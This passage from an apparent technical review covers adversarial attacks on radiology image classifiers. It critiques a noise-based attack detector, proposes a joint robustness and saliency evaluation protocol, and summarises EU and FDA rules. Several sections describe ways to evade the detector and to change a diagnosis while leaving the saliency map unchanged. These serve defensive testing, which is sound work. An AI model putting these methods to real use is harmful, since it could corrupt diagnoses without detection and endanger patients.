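*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposed a detector that needs no training. It adds random noise to an image, with a standard deviation of about 8 grey levels, and compares the classifier's output before and after. The output usually stays nearly the same for clean images but tends to move back towards the original class for attacked ones. The detector flags an image when the change exceeds twice the standard deviation found for clean images.

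On chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and raised false alarms for 3.0% of clean ones. At that rate, a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day, with almost none under attack, would get about 30 false alarms a day.

The attacks in this test were unusually easy to catch. The repeated-step attacks stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer. This leaves an image just across the boundary between the classes, where a little noise can push it back. The test also excluded failed attacks. Detection fell to 86.1% in another test that included them.

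In the weighted-sum example, whether this noise undoes an attack depends largely on how early the attack stops. With a mean weight of 0.001, the noise typically changes the score by only 0.007. That could easily reverse the classification of an image with a score of −0.005, but would have almost no effect on one that the attacker had pushed down to −0.39.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of their method. They didn't try to make one. Their argument is that noise destroys information, so an attack that survives it would be difficult to create. But attackers have a standard method for random defences, which is to average over the randomness:

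$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x+\delta+\eta_i,\,y)$$

Each $\eta_i$ is a fresh sample of the detector's noise. A perturbation that solves this problem still produces the wrong answer when noise is added, so the output changes little and the detector isn't triggered. An attacker could also make the network's internal response to a fractured wrist match its response to a healthy one. Tramèr and colleagues found that matching internal responses was effective against many detectors. One of the thirteen defences they broke also relied on how random noise changes a network's scores. The 94.8% therefore applies only to attackers who don't know that the detector exists.

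### A joint protocol

None of these 2026 studies scored saliency maps, so robustness and interpretability are still largely tested separately. A joint test should begin with networks that differ only in their training, such as the 20 fracture networks proposed earlier, so that effects of architecture aren't mistaken for effects of robustness. If the robust networks have an extra component, such as a smoothing block, the standard ones need it too. A network with two branches needs a separate result for each branch, based on that branch's own prediction and saliency map.

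The team should train and attack at several values of ε. With only one value, they can't detect a faulty attack and may miss the point at which more robustness starts to make the maps worse, an effect Srinivas and colleagues found on photographs. At each ε, radiologists should read a sample of attacked images mixed with unaltered ones, and read some of the unaltered ones twice. If the attack changes their readings more often than they change between two readings of the same unaltered image, ε is too large for that kind of image.

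The attack should be adaptive, and it should target the map as well as the answer. Two separate tests might each look acceptable while an attacker could still reverse the diagnosis and leave the map as it was. To look for such perturbations, the team can maximise

$$L(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,D\big(M(x+\delta),M(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far the map has moved and λ sets how much that matters. Hidden gradients can spoil this test too. Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, the gradient map is constant, so its own derivative is zero and a simple attack can't see how to steer it. The team can compute the perturbation on a copy of the network with rounded ReLUs and then test it on the original.

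The result could be a rate of silent failures. If $f$ gives the classifier's answer and τ is the similarity at which two maps look alike, it is

$$S=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_j+\delta_j)\ne y_j\ \text{ and }\ \text{sim}\big(M(x_j),M(x_j+\delta_j)\big)\ge\tau\big]$$

This is easier to interpret than prediction-saliency correlation, which depends on how much the predictions vary. $S$ also always lies between the clean error and the robust error. It can't be lower than the clean error because a perturbation of zero leaves the map unchanged, so every error on an unaltered image counts. For a network with 94% clean accuracy and a true robust accuracy of 87%, $S$ must lie between 6% and 13%. For a standard network with the same clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, it could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Robust training therefore limits silent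 failures even if it doesn't improve the map.

Data from another hospital are essential because resistance to PGD doesn't predict how well a network performs on images from new scanners and patients. The team should report results with both the original cut-off and one adjusted to the new hospital, since a shift in all the scores is easier to fix than a loss of the ability to distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. They should also score the maps at the new hospital, because a network that relied on a marker used only at the first may highlight something quite different there.

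Researchers rarely score maps at all. Among 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021 that used deep learning, 179 included some form of explanation, but only one used a formal measure of its quality, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. Measures of alignment and stability need a comparison with chance, for example

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

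For alignment, the chance level is the coverage of maps swapped between patients, as proposed earlier. If a map covers 30% of fracture points and a swapped map covers 20%, the corrected score is only 0.125. For stability, the chance level is the similarity between the maps of two different patients, so a method that highlights the same region in every image gets no credit for stability.

To test faithfulness, the team needs a case where it knows what the network relies on. It could add a marker to most of the fractured wrists in a training set, train a network, and confirm that the network's predictions change when the marker is removed from test images. A faithful map should highlight the marker for this network but not for one trained without markers. Running this test on both standard and robust networks would show whether robust training makes maps more faithful or only makes them look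 tidier.

Finally, radiologists should diagnose patients with the system, because ratings of the maps don't show whether decisions improve. They would read comparable images in four conditions: without help, with only the classifier's answer, with the answer and a standard network's map, and with the answer and a robust network's map. The answers in the last two conditions should be equally accurate so that the maps can be compared fairly. The most important outcome is how often radiologists accept a wrong answer.

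Detecting a fall in that share from 30% to 20%, with the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, takes about 290 readings of wrong answers in each condition. If the classifier is wrong for one patient in ten, a random sample would need 2,900 readings per condition to include that many. The team would therefore have to add errors, some of them from attacked images, but readers who notice many errors may trust the system less than they would in ordinary work. Readings by the same radiologist are not independent, so the study would need more readings than these estimates.

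### What regulators require

No such protocol is mandatory. The EU's AI Act treats many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't specify a particular attack or ε. The Act also requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. However, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that the Act's individual right to an explanation doesn't cover medical devices. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to August 2, 2028.

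In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software for medical image analysis as a device, whether or not the software explains its answers. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding principles under which manufacturers should describe a device's performance and limits and, where appropriate, how its model works. The principles don't require saliency maps. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 lists inputs designed to deceive a model among the security threats that manufacturers should consider, but doesn't prescribe a specific test.
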